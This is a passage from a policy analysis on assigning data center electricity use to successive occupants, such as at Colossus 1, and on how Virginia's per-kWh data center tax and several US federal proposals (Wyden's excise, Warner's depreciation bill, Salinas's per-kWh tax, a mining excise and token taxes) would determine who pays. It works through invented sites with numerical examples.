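A record with an open end date also needs a date for the next check. For Anthropic, this should be in January 2027, when the first notice becomes possible. Under the October terms, neither company could leave on its own before early April, or possibly the end of May if the second agreement covers Colossus 1.

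### A 300 MW site with two firms in one year

An invented site shows how much the handover date and the meter reading matter. It can draw 300 MW in total, including overhead. The first firm uses it from January 1 to May 31, which is 151 days, at 40% of that load. The second uses it for the remaining 214 days at 90%. The site has one user at a time and no generation of its own, so the site meter is enough:

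first firm = 300 MW × 40% × 24 hours × 151 days = 434,880 MWh

second firm = 300 MW × 90% × 24 hours × 214 days = 1,386,720 MWh.

The total is 1,821,600 MWh, and the first firm's share is 24%. An analyst without the reading at the handover might divide the year's total by days, or assign it all to the firm that was there on December 31:

| Method | First firm (MWh) | Second firm (MWh) | First firm's share |
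|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at the handover | 434,880 | 1,386,720 | 24% |
| Days of occupancy | 753,600 | 1,068,000 | 41% |
| Year-end snapshot | 0 | 1,821,600 | 0% |

Counting days overstates the first firm's electricity by 73% because it assumes that both firms ran the site equally hard. That assumption is especially doubtful in a handover like the one at Colossus 1, since a firm with a busy data center has less reason to rent it to a competitor. The snapshot is less accurate for the first firm, because it omits that firm's electricity entirely, and it overstates the second firm's by 31%.

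Counting days is correct for average capacity over the year, though. Suppose the site held 240,000 H100e all year. The first firm had the use of that capacity for 41% of the year, an annual average of about 99,000 H100e, and the second had an average of about 141,000. A snapshot is also correct for showing which firm controls the chips at the end of the year. The same record can therefore give the first firm a share of 24%, 41% or zero without contradiction, as long as each figure is labeled with the quantity it measures.

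A bill that spans the change of occupant can cause an error even when everyone agrees on the date. Suppose a billing period runs from May 16 to June 15 and the utility provides only the total, 143,280 MWh. The first firm was there for 16 of the 31 days, so dividing by days assigns it 73,951 MWh, but it actually used 46,080 MWh. Its share of the year's electricity would rise from 23.9% to 25.4%, a small error over a year but a large one on that month's bill. Hourly readings, which utilities usually have for customers of this size, remove the error.

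Hourly readings can also help to find an unknown handover date. At this site, the load would jump from 120 to 270 MW on June 1. That is decent evidence that something changed, but not that a new firm arrived, because the first firm might have started a large training run. A new firm can also take over without changing the load at first. If the second firm took over on May 6 and tested its software at the old load until the end of May, the jump would come 26 days after the handover. The first firm's true use would then be 360,000 MWh, or 20% of the total instead of 24%.

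Many handovers happen in stages. Suppose the second firm gets half of the halls on May 1 and the rest on June 1, and that each firm runs its own half at its usual rate. In May, the first firm uses 44,640 MWh and the second uses 100,440 MWh. Over the year, the first firm's share is 21%. A record with a single handover date would give 18% if the date were May 1 and 26% if it were June 1, and no reading of the site meter could correct this. The analyst would need submeters for the halls and a separate row for each half. (If some halls stood empty in between, the electricity for their lights and cooling could go to the operator, as with any departing tenant's overhead.)

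The SpaceX agreement covers both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so the reduced fee in May and June could reflect a staged handover at Colossus 1 or chips that SpaceX was still making available at Colossus 2.

### What stays with the grid contract

The contract with the utility usually continues after an occupant leaves. It sets a contracted capacity, which the utility may have built lines and substations to supply, and it can require the account holder to pay for that capacity for years. The account holder is not necessarily the firm that left.

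Dominion Energy Virginia's rate for its largest customers, which starts in January 2027, will require them to pay for at least 85% of their contracted distribution and transmission demand and 60% of their contracted generation demand. If the 300 MW site were on this rate and drew power steadily, the minimums would be 255 MW for distribution and transmission and 180 MW for generation.

The cost depends on the price of each, so assume $5 per kilowatt per month for the wires and $10 for generation. (These prices are invented, and energy charges would come on top.)

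| | Actual demand | Wires demand billed | Generation demand billed | Monthly demand charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 120 MW | 255 MW | 180 MW | $3.075 million |
| Second firm | 270 MW | 270 MW | 270 MW | $4.05 million |
| Empty site | 0 | 255 MW | 180 MW | $3.075 million |

The first firm pays the same demand charges as an empty site. Without the minimums, it would pay $1.8 million a month, which is $1.275 million less. The minimums don't affect the second firm because its demand is above both of them.

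This also makes demand charges a poor source for attribution. The account holder paid for 255 MW of delivery capacity during the first 151 days. An analyst who took this as the load would calculate 924,120 MWh, more than twice what the site used. If the site then stood empty for three months, the account holder would still owe $9.2 million in demand charges for almost no electricity.

AEP Ohio, which delivers power in much of the state, has a similar rule. Since 2025, Ohio's utility commission has required AEP Ohio's new data center customers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. That period includes up to four years for the site to ramp up. Customers must also show that they can afford the commitment, and they pay an exit fee if they cancel the project or can't meet their obligations. Ohio customers can buy generation from competing suppliers,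 so the minimum is mainly a commitment to pay for delivery.

A 12-year commitment is much longer than many occupants can be held to. If a customer at an Ohio site had the same right to leave that Anthropic has at Colossus 1, it could be gone 90 days after giving notice, while the account holder still owed years of minimum payments. At the invented wires price, 255 MW would cost $1.275 million a month, or $153 million over ten years. The operator can look for another customer, and the second firm in the example would suit it well, but the minimum payments continue even if the hall is empty.

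The effect of a departure therefore depends on which role has changed:

| What happens | Likely effect on the grid contract |
|---|---|
| The user leaves and the account holder stays | None. The account holder still owes the minimum. |
| The landlord sells the building, but a tenant holds the account | Often none, though the utility may need new rights of access. |
| The account holder leaves and a new firm takes its place | The utility must approve an assignment or sign a new contract. |
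| Another company buys the account holder | The legal customer stays the same, but the contract may require notice or consent. |
| The account holder leaves and nobody takes its place | The minimum continues, or the contract ends with an exit fee. |

An assignment transfers the existing contract to a new customer. The utility will usually want to approve it, because a new customer with weak finances could be unable to make the minimum payments. It may also ask for collateral, such as a cash deposit or a bank's promise to pay. If the invented contract required a year of minimum demand charges as collateral, or $36.9 million, the utility would want the second firm's collateral in place before it returned the first firm's. It might also keep the first firm liable if the second stopped paying, in which case the record should show the first firm as a guarantor after its last day as account holder.

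Ending the contract and starting a new one could cost far more. With an exit fee of three years' minimum charges, the first firm would owe $110.7 million. The second firm would have to apply for capacity again, possibly behind other applicants, and might get less than 300 MW. Assignment avoids both problems and is easy to justify to the utility here because the new customer would use more of the capacity than the old one.

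The record should list these obligations under the connection, each with its start date, its end date and the firm that owes it. For the invented site, a 12-year contract that began in 2025 would run through 2036, even though the site's first user left one May and the second might leave at any time.

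## Collecting a tax at the meter

Virginia taxes data centers through the utility account, which often stays in place when the firms inside change. In late June 2026, its legislature approved a tax of $0.011 on every kilowatt-hour a data center uses from July 2026 through June 2028, or $11 per MWh. The invented site that draws a steady 100 MW would owe

876,000 MWh × $11 = $9.64 million a year,

which adds about 18% to the $52.6 million it pays for energy at $60 per MWh. The governor has described the tax as the first statewide one of its kind in the US, according to Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, an analysis from the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification company.

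The tax applies to energy use, not contracted capacity, so an empty building that still owes millions in minimum demand charges would owe almost no tax.

### Which sites and which electricity

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), an item in the state budget, defines a data center as a facility whose primary services are storing, managing and processing digital data, with equipment for at least 1 MW of electrical power and cooling. It exempts facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications services.

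Because the threshold depends on capacity, a 1.2 MW facility that draws only 0.3 MW owes about $29,000 a year, while a 0.9 MW facility running at full load owes nothing.

The threshold applies to the facility, and the tax applies to the electricity consumed there, which suggests that several meters serving one facility count together. A building with two 0.6 MW connections would then be taxable, though neither reaches 1 MW. But the statute doesn't define "facility". Two 0.6 MW buildings on one campus could be a single data center that owes $116,000 a year at full load, or two data centers that are both exempt. It's also unclear whether a bank's 1 MW computer room in an office tower is taxable, because computing is the main purpose of the room but not of the tower.

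Self-supplied electricity is taxable at the same rate, including power from an off-site generator if it can lawfully reach the site without going through a utility, a cooperative or a competitive supplier. A firm therefore can't avoid the tax by putting gas turbines behind the site meter. Donnellan notes that on-site solar gets no discount.

### Who owes the tax

The statute defines a data center operator broadly, as anyone who "owns, operates, or occupies a data center in the Commonwealth". At the invented 100 MW site, this clearly covers the landlord, the operator, the bank and the cloud company. It might also cover the AI developer, which uses the chips in two halls but owns nothing there and leases no space.

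When several firms qualify, a second rule puts the tax only on "the person responsible for payment of the electric utility account" for that service point. At the invented site, that is the landlord, although it runs no computers. If the landlord doesn't pay, the statute gives the state no claim on the other firms.

The phrase "responsible for payment" could itself cause disputes. A lease might keep the account in the landlord's name but require the tenant to pay the utility directly. The utility would regard the landlord as its customer, but the landlord could argue that the lease made the tenant responsible. Donnellan writes that operators of buildings with several tenants may need to review their contract terms, submetering arrangements and audit rights.

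Liability follows each account, so one site can have several taxpayers. For self-supplied electricity, the firm responsible for the generation owes the tax. The campus in the earlier example, with two utility meters and its own turbines, would have these amounts for one day if each meter had its own account:

| Source | Electricity (MWh) | Tax | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility account | 1,500 | $16,500 | Whoever is responsible for that account |
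| Second utility account | 900 | $9,900 | Whoever is responsible for that account |
| Gas turbines | 400 | $4,400 | The firm responsible for the turbines |
| Total | 2,800 | $30,800 | |

The data center used only 2,700 MWh, because 100 MWh went to the warehouse next door, so the correct tax would be $29,700. But the statute has no procedure for subtracting electricity that passes through to a neighbor. A supplier that taxed everything its meters recorded would overcharge the site by $1,100 a day, or about $400,000 a year. The account holder would need a submeter reading to prove the overcharge.

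### From the meter to the state

The State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities, collects the tax. It uses the procedures of an older tax on electricity customers, set out in the Code of Virginia's *Electric Utility Consumption Tax*. Large users pay the older tax at $0.000875 per kWh on most of their electricity. The data center tax is more than 12 times as high, and data centers pay both.

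A supplier has to know which of its accounts serve data centers before it can charge the tax, and utilities' broad customer classes don't show this. The statute doesn't create a registry, but it requires the Commission to issue guidelines within 60 days and lets it make any further rules it needs. A useful registry would list each site's address, operator, account numbers and generators. If the campus registered only its first utility account, the state would lose $9,900 a day on the second, or $3.6 million a year.

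The supplier then adds the tax to the bill as a separate line. Some customers buy electricity from one company and pay another to deliver it. If both send bills, the company that delivers the electricity collects the tax, so the customer isn't charged twice.

The tax is the customer's debt to the state until the customer pays it. The supplier then holds the money in trust and must send it to the Commission by the end of the following month. For example, if a customer pays in December for electricity used in October and billed in November, the supplier must send the tax by January 31. A supplier that sends it late owes a 10% penalty.

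The supplier doesn't have to cover tax that its customers fail to pay. If a customer pays for the electricity but refuses to pay the tax, the supplier reports the customer's name and address to the Commission. If a customer doesn't pay the bill at all, the supplier uses its normal collection methods and divides whatever it recovers between the electricity and the tax. For example, if the supplier recovers half of a bill with $5.18 million for energy and $950,000 for tax, a proportional division would send $475,000 to the state.

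Firms that generate their own electricity pay the Commission directly, by the end of the month after they use it. October's tax is therefore due on November 30, two months earlier than in the example above. They also report their usage every quarter to the state's Department of Environmental Quality, which checks the figures with the Commission. Because the reports are quarterly, an error in a January payment might not be found until April or later.

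Auditing utility-supplied electricity is fairly simple. The Commission can examine a supplier's books and compare the meter readings, the tax on the bills, the customers' payments and the money the Commission received. It doesn't need submeters or any information about the computing. The older law lets the Commission examine the books only of companies that deliver electricity or bill for it. The data center tax adopts the same audit rules with any necessary changes, which presumably extends them to firms that supply their own electricity. The tax also relies on the older law for rules on interest and appeals, but that law contains none, so a firm that disputes a charge would have to rely on the Commission's guidelines or general tax law.

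The collector may need to know who uses the electricity in one case. The older tax exempts electricity used by federal, state and local agencies. If that exemption carries over, it fits badly with a tax on the account holder, who may not be the user. Suppose a federal agency took over the bank's hall at the invented site. The landlord might owe $2.41 million a year on the hall's 219,000 MWh, or nothing. If the exemption covered only the agency's servers, the landlord would still owe $482,000 on the hall's share of the overhead, and the collector would need submeters and an allocation formula.

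### The $600 million limit

The state can put no more than $600 million a year from the tax into its general fund. At $0.011 per kWh, reaching that amount takes

$600 million ÷ $0.011 = 54.5 billion kWh, or 54.5 TWh,

which is an average load of about 6.2 GW. The state keeps collecting above the limit, but the excess, after administrative costs, goes into a fund for refunds. Each operator's refund is

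(total collected − $600 million − administrative costs) × tax the operator paid ÷ total collected.

Suppose Virginia's data centers use 60 TWh in a fiscal year. The state collects $660 million and refunds the $60 million excess, which is $1 per MWh if administrative costs are negligible, so the net tax is $10 per MWh. At 80 TWh, the refund would be $3.50 per MWh and the net tax $7.50.

Donnellan calculates that a site with a maximum load of 100 MW, averaging 90% of that, would owe about $8.7 million a year before any refund. If statewide use were 60 TWh, it would get back about $790,000. An operator can't know its net rate during the year, because the rate depends on how much electricity every other data center uses.

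Refunds come in the following fiscal year and earn no interest. The tax expires at the end of June 2028, but any refund for its last year will arrive between July 2028 and June 2029, by which time some of the firms that paid it may have left.

### When the tenant or the account holder changes

The tax record stays the same when only the tenant changes. If Colossus 1 had been in Virginia, its handover from xAI to Anthropic would not have changed who owed the tax, as long as xAI or an affiliate held the utility account.

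A new account holder owes tax only on the electricity delivered through its own account. The previous account holder still owes any tax it left unpaid, and the tax's own rules don't transfer that debt to the new one. The meter reading on the handover day therefore affects how much tax each firm owes. In the earlier example of a bill that spanned a handover, dividing the electricity by days assigned the first firm 27,871 MWh too much, which amounts to $307,000 of tax at Virginia's rate.

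The new account must also be added to the supplier's list of data centers. A registry that identifies sites by account number could lose the site when the old account closes. Using the service point's permanent identifier would prevent this. If a 300 MW site running at 90% load dropped off the list for December and January, the bills would omit $4.4 million of tax.

Refunds are harder because they arrive after the year has ended. Suppose the first firm in the 300 MW example occupies the site from July 1 to November 30, 2026, at 40% load, and the second occupies it from December 1 to June 30, 2027, at 90%:

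| | Electricity (MWh) | Tax | Refund at $1 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's period | 440,640 | $4,847,040 | $440,640 |
| Second firm's period | 1,373,760 | $15,111,360 | $1,373,760 |
| Year | 1,814,400 | $19,958,400 | $1,814,400 |

If each firm had its own utility account, each is entitled to the refund on the tax it paid. But the supplier must credit a refund to the operator's account, and the first firm's account closed at least seven months before any refund could arrive. The statute has no rule for closed accounts. A supplier could send a check or credit another of the firm's accounts, but the Commission would have to settle this in its guidelines. Crediting the site's current account would be wrong because it would give the first firm's refund to the second firm.

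The result is different if a landlord held the account throughout and passed the tax on to its tenants. The landlord is the only taxpayer, so the whole $1,814,400 goes to its account. The first firm funded almost a quarter of that but has no claim under the statute. What it gets depends on the lease:

| What the leases provide | First firm gets | Second firm gets | Landlord keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
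| Landlord passes on each bill at cost, including credits | 0 | $1,814,400 | 0 |
| Tenants share refunds in proportion to the tax they funded | $440,640 | $1,373,760 | 0 |
| Tenants pay the tax, with no mention of refunds | Probably 0 | Uncertain | Up to $1,814,400 |

The case in the first row is the most likely to surprise a tenant. A lease that passes on utility bills at cost gives the credit to whoever is the tenant when it arrives, even though the terms look fair. A departing tenant should therefore ask for a clause that survives the end of the lease and requires the landlord to forward the tenant's share of the credit. The landlord would need to keep the handover reading and, in a building with several tenants, the submeter readings for the whole fiscal year.

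### The first receipts and the coming review

The first collection, in September 2026, covered electricity used in July and August. On October 20, the Commission told the state Senate's budget committee that it had expected about $100 million but collected about $26 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). Officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*).

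Neither report gives a cause for the shortfall. At $11 per MWh, $26 million corresponds to 2.4 TWh, or an average load of 1.6 GW over the two months, while the expected $100 million corresponds to 6.1 GW. The $26 million is the total of payments received and may not reflect how much electricity the data centers used, since late payments, accounts missing from the suppliers' lists and lower consumption would each reduce receipts. To reach $600 million by the end of the fiscal year, the state needs another $574 million, or about $57 million for each of the ten remaining months of use.

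Delegate John McAuliff, whose district includes part of Loudoun County, told NOTUS in *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers* that the tax would show the state how much electricity data centers use, because the limit applies only to the money the state keeps. (The article gives the rate as $0.11 per kWh, ten times too high.) McAuliff is right about the limit. With full compliance, the receipts would give a statewide total that includes self-supplied electricity, which few other US sources measure. But they would identify account holders, so they wouldn't show how much electricity a particular AI developer used.

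The tax was part of a budget agreement that kept Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment. According to Donnellan, data center firms reported about $1.94 billion in benefits from the exemption on $33.2 billion of purchases in fiscal year 2025, but nobody independently verified the figures. The $600 million is less than a third of the reported benefits. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that staff of the legislature's audit commission found in November that the exemption returned 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar.

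Comparing the amounts of the sales tax exemption and the electricity tax makes sense for the state's budget but not for individual firms, because the exemption goes to whoever buys the equipment and the holder of the utility account owes the tax. At the hypothetical site, the cloud company saves sales tax on its chips, while the landlord owes the electricity tax.

A joint subcommittee of 12 legislators is reviewing the exemption and must also recommend ways to raise revenue directly from the industry. Its report is due by December 15, 2026, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee. The legislature could then consider the matter in its 2027 session, more than a year before the electricity tax expires.

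### Nordic tax reductions and the Swedish audits

The Nordic countries instead offered data centers a reduced electricity tax rate to attract them. Donnellan writes that Sweden and Norway have since ended their reductions, and that Finland scheduled its move to the general rate for July 2026.

Sweden introduced its reduction in 2017 and withdrew it in July 2023. The rate rose from less than 1 öre per kWh to more than 35 öre (over three US cents), about three times Virginia's tax. The invented site uses 876,000 MWh a year, so its annual tax would rise by roughly 300 million kronor.

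A reduced rate and a special tax give firms opposite reasons to misdescribe a site. Under Sweden's reduced rate, a firm gained if its building counted as a data center. Under Virginia's special tax, a firm gains if its building counts as something else, such as a communications facility, or if its capacity stays below 1 MW. A tax authority therefore has to look for false claims of data center status under a reduced rate and for undeclared data centers under a special tax.

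The Swedish Tax Agency had a harder problem with cryptocurrency mines, because their tax treatment depended on what the computers did and for whom. The largest sums at stake were in value-added tax (VAT) rather than electricity tax. A company that sells computing services charges VAT on its sales and can deduct the VAT it pays on equipment and electricity. A company that mines cryptocurrency for itself has no customer to charge, so it generally can't make those deductions.

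The agency examined 21 companies that had run mining data centers between 2020 and 2023. In 2024, it reported that 18 of them had given misleading or incomplete information about their business, and it demanded a total of about 990 million kronor. Companies could challenge the agency's decisions in court.

An electricity meter would not have helped the auditors much, because a machine draws the same power whether it mines for its owner or for a paying customer. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to examine contracts and invoices, check whether the customers are real and independent, and trace who received the cryptocurrency.

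A Virginia tax that applied only to AI would require the same kind of evidence. At the invented site, the landlord would owe the tax but would have to get that evidence from the cloud company and the AI developer.

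## Collecting a tax from the operator or the customer

Virginia bills its tax to the firm that holds the utility account, which may know nothing about the computing done in the data center. Several proposals in Congress would instead tax a firm further down the supply chain, on the money it earns or the AI service it sells. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts such ideas by who would pay. Operators, owners, investors and cloud providers would pay the data center taxes, while AI companies and their business customers would pay the taxes on AI products.

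Taxing the customer rather than the operator makes it easier to single out AI but harder to find a reliable amount to tax. A utility meters a site's electricity no matter which firms use it, whereas receipts depend on how the firms write their contracts.

### A tax on the operator's receipts

In August 2026, Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, working for its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, published a white paper titled *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. It includes a "low single-digit" tax on operators' gross receipts, meaning everything an operator earns from its US data centers before deducting costs. The examples below assume a rate of 2%.

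The staff define the operator as, generally, the firm responsible for running and maintaining the data center and able to sell its services. This is often the legal owner, but if the owner leaves those jobs to another firm, that firm owes the tax. Unlike in Virginia, it doesn't matter who holds the utility account.

At the invented 100 MW site, this rules out the landlord, but both the operator, which sells space and power, and the cloud company, which sells computing, might qualify. If the operator takes in $190 million a year and the cloud company takes in $700 million, the tax would be $3.8 million for the operator or $14 million for the cloud company. If both owe it, the total is $17.8 million, and the tax applies twice to the cloud company's rent, once as part of what its customers pay and again when the operator receives it. Who owes the tax depends on what counts as "the services of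 that data center", which the staff don't define.

In its *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's Data Center Tax Proposal* (2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen urged the staff to define the operator carefully and to consider taxing private equity firms that own data centers without running them.

The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments that serve only their own company's employees, and small local operators that don't sell services to a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and technology companies). A small operator could therefore become taxable by taking on a new customer, even if its building and machines stayed the same.

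Data centers with older equipment would also get tax relief. If a data center had $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%. The largest firms would not get this reduction.

### Why receipts can be missing or too low

A firm that runs its own AI models in its own data center has no customer for the computing, so it has no receipts from it to tax. xAI was in roughly this position while it trained its models at Colossus 1. After the handover, a 2% tax on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic first agreed to pay for chips there and at Colossus 2 would raise $300 million a year, though the machines at Colossus 1 were much the same as before.

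Partial common ownership can cause a subtler problem. An operator that sells computing to a company in which it has a large stake may accept a low price because, as a part owner, it gets back some of what the company saves.

In a whole-site lease, the customer can influence how much the operator receives. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff give the example of a hyperscaler that guarantees, before construction, that it will lease all of a data center's servers and storage for many years. Suppose such a customer pays the operator $150 million a year, including $50 million for electricity. If it instead pays the utility directly through its own account, the operator's receipts fall to $100 million and the tax falls from $3 million to $2 million. If the customer also starts running the site, it may become the operator itself, and would then have no sales to tax.

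### The deemed minimum

The staff's remedy is to calculate what a data center ought to earn, given its costs, and to tax that amount if it is higher than actual receipts:

deemed minimum receipts = (a portion of asset costs + annual expenses) × (1 + profit markup)

taxable receipts = the greater of actual receipts and deemed minimum receipts.

Annual expenses include rent, wages and electricity. The markup would reflect returns in the technology industry. The staff give no figure for the markup or for the portion of asset costs. Their description could also be read as allowing the markup to be applied in more than one way.

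If an operator has more than $25 billion of data center assets, measured at their original cost, the test would apply to every data center it owns, leases or operates. If a customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services, the test would apply to any data center where it uses more than half of the services. The thresholds for both kinds of firm are examples rather than settled figures.

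An invented site shows what the second trigger does. A cloud company owns and runs the site, whose building and chips cost $3 billion, all bought since 2024. It has $6 billion of data center assets in total, so it is well below $25 billion. In the first year, its main customer is a small AI firm that uses 70% of the services. In the second, a large AI company takes over that 70% and negotiates a lower price. If a fifth of the asset cost counts each year, annual expenses are $100 million and the markup is 15%, the deemed minimum is

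($600 million + $100 million) × 1.15 = $805 million.

| | Small main customer | Large main customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's spending on data center services at all sites | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Its share of this site's services | 70% | 70% |
| Operator's actual receipts | $700 million | $660 million |
| Deemed minimum | Does not apply | $805 million |
| Taxable receipts | $700 million | $805 million |
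| Tax at 2% | $14.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Who owes it | Operator | Operator |

The operator owes the tax in both years. Its bill rises by $2.1 million even though its receipts fall by $40 million. If the large customer had paid enough to bring receipts to $900 million, the minimum would have made no difference and the tax would have been $18 million.

To calculate its own tax, the operator now needs to know how much its customer spends at other companies' data centers. The operator can't see that spending, and the customer may regard it as secret. The simplest fix, which the staff don't propose, is probably a certificate in which each large customer states whether it spends more than $2 billion, without giving the amount.

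They also don't explain how to measure "more than half". A customer could have 60% of a site's power but 40% of its receipts if it had negotiated a low price. In the year of a handover, the result also depends on the period measured. If the large company arrives on July 1 and uses 70% of the services from then on, its share over the whole year is about 35%, and the minimum wouldn't apply until the following year. If the test were based on December 31, the minimum would apply in the year it arrived.

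Colossus 1 would be a clearer case. Anthropic spends far more than $2 billion a year on computing and has the use of the whole site, so the minimum would apply regardless of how many assets SpaceX has. TeraWulf's sites with Fluidstack are harder because Google backs some of Fluidstack's commitments, and the staff would extend the rules to guarantees that are "tantamount to being in control". A guarantor that pays only if Fluidstack defaults may not have control, but one that could also choose the tenant might.

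The staff are considering a limited credit for firms that pay on the deemed minimum one year and on actual receipts the next. In the example, the minimum adds $2.9 million to the second year's tax, which would otherwise have been $13.2 million (2% of $660 million). A credit could return some of the $2.9 million if receipts later rose above the minimum.

On October 23, Wyden released draft legislation for a data center tax package, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The package still puts the excise on operators. The announcement adds research and development credits to the tax breaks that data centers would lose, but it doesn't include a rate or thresholds. The $25 billion and $2 billion figures come from the August white paper and need to be checked against the October text.

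The tax breaks matter for attribution because different firms receive them. Ending accelerated depreciation would affect whoever buys the equipment. The white paper also proposes that rent from new data centers not qualify for the favorable tax treatment of real estate investment trusts, which would affect landlords. Roundtable Weekly, a real estate industry newsletter, objects that this would penalize data centers by excluding them from rules that apply to other kinds of investment.

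### Warner's bill and the equipment's owner

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would end "bonus depreciation" for AI data centers without creating a new tax. Bonus depreciation lets a firm deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year.

Suppose the cloud company buys $1 billion of chips and has enough profit to use the deduction. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, it now saves $210 million in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year. The total saving would be the same, but most of it would come later. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, with small annual losses from 2034 onward as companies claim the delayed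 deductions. They work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes the bill.

They describe the bill as denying the deduction to businesses that control AI data centers. Its wording is broader than that: it covers "any property used in an AI data center", whoever owns it. An AI data center must contain at least one graphics processor, and at least 20% of it must be "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". The invented site easily qualifies, with AI chips in three of its four halls. The bank would therefore lose the deduction on new servers in its own hall because of its neighbors. (A building with one of the top two LEED environmental ratings, Gold or Platinum, would be exempt.)

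As Lautz and colleagues point out, the bill doesn't specify how to measure the 20%. Suppose a building has ten halls of equal size. One holds AI chips and draws 12 MW, and the other nine draw 4 MW each. AI takes up 10% of the floor area but 25% of the power, so whether the building is covered depends on which measure is used. The bill also has no rule for a building that reaches 20% later. A firm could take the full deduction on new cooling equipment and sign its first AI tenant the following year.

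The other half of the bill would require operators of data centers with a power demand of at least 25 MW to report their monthly electricity, peak demand, on-site generation and PUE each year. The US government would publish the reports for individual sites, which the EU doesn't do and the planned EIA survey wouldn't do. An operator that knowingly failed to report could owe up to $100,000 a day and couldn't use a confidentiality agreement as a defense. But the bill asks for electricity "contracted for or consumed", which are different quantities, and doesn't require operators to name their tenants.

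### A federal tax per kilowatt-hour

Representative Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102, is the House bill projected to raise about $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. It would charge one cent per kWh on electricity used by data centers with more than 1 MW of power capacity. Techstrong IT reports that the bill would cover utility power and on-site generation and split the money equally among five federal programs.

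The hypothetical site would owe $8.76 million a year, or $18.4 million if it were in Virginia and also owed that state's tax. Techstrong describes the bill as a tax on data centers, a description that doesn't specify which firm at a shared site would owe it. A federal collector could charge the account holder, as Virginia does, or the operator, and the total for the site would be the same.

The projection implies 176 TWh of taxable electricity, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of US data center use in 2023. Much of the AI building boom came after that, so receipts would probably be higher than projected if most sites paid.

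| Proposal | Who would pay more | Base | What a change of customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's excise | Operator | Actual receipts or the deemed minimum | May trigger the minimum or end a small operator's exemption |
| Warner's bill | Each firm that buys equipment for an AI data center | Timing of deductions for new equipment | May move the site across the 20% line |
| Salinas's bill | Depends on its definition of the taxpayer | Electricity used | Nothing, unless electricity use changes |

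### The mining excise and the lessor's figure

The US Treasury had earlier proposed an electricity tax on the firm that uses the computers. The White House (2023) presented it as a way to address the economic and environmental costs of cryptocurrency mining. Under a later version, in the U.S. Treasury's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals*, any firm that mined digital assets would have owed 30% of the cost of the electricity used for mining, whether it owned or leased the machines. The rate would have been 10% in the first year and 20% in the second before reaching 30%. Congress never enacted the tax.

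A miner with its own machines and its own utility account could have calculated the tax from its bills. A miner that leased computing would have had to report the value of the lessor's electricity that was "attributable to the leased capacity". It would have needed to get that figure from the lessor because it would not have had a bill for the electricity.

Suppose a lessor's site uses 100,000 MWh a year at $60 per MWh, and its submeters record 80,000 MWh of computing. One miner leases half of the machines and uses 40,000 MWh:

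| What counts as attributable | Electricity | Cost | Tax at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machines only | 40,000 MWh | $2.4 million | $720,000 |
| The machines and a proportional share of overhead | 50,000 MWh | $3.0 million | $900,000 |

Treasury didn't specify either method. The lessor would owe no tax on the leased machines and might prefer the lower figure to keep its customer happy. The government would therefore have needed the authority to audit the lessor as well as the taxpayer. It would also have had to choose how to value electricity that no utility had billed. Treasury proposed taxing the estimated cost of off-grid electricity.

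The same design would be harder to apply to AI at the invented 100 MW site. The AI developer's two halls account for 438,000 MWh of electricity, which costs $26.3 million, so a 30% tax would be $7.9 million. To calculate this, the developer would need information from the landlord, the operator and the cloud company, but it has a contract only with the cloud company.

Liability would also depend on the activity rather than the site. A mining excise on Helios would have ended when Galaxy converted the site from mining to AI computing, even if the AI tenant later used more electricity than the miners had.

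### Taxing tokens

A tax on AI use doesn't require calculating how much data center electricity each firm uses. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, would tax firms that develop AI models or sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). The tax would apply to the value of the tokens a company sells or to its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The rate would rise with unemployment. Bill Gates has also suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

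The main practical argument for taxing tokens is that the records already exist. An op-ed in The American Prospect points out that AI companies track usage to know what to charge their largest customers. A company could add up each customer's tokens for the month, multiply them by their prices, apply the tax rate and pay the government. It might add the tax to its customers' invoices, but under Casar's bill the company would owe the tax either way.

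For example, the insurer that uses the developer's model to summarize claims might pay for 8 billion input tokens in a month at $2 per million and 2 billion output tokens at $10 per million. The bill would be $16,000 + $20,000 = $36,000, and a 3% tax on it would be $1,080. A fixed tax of 10 cents per million tokens would raise almost the same amount, $1,000. If the developer then halved its prices, the 3% tax would fall to $540 while the fixed tax stayed at $1,000.

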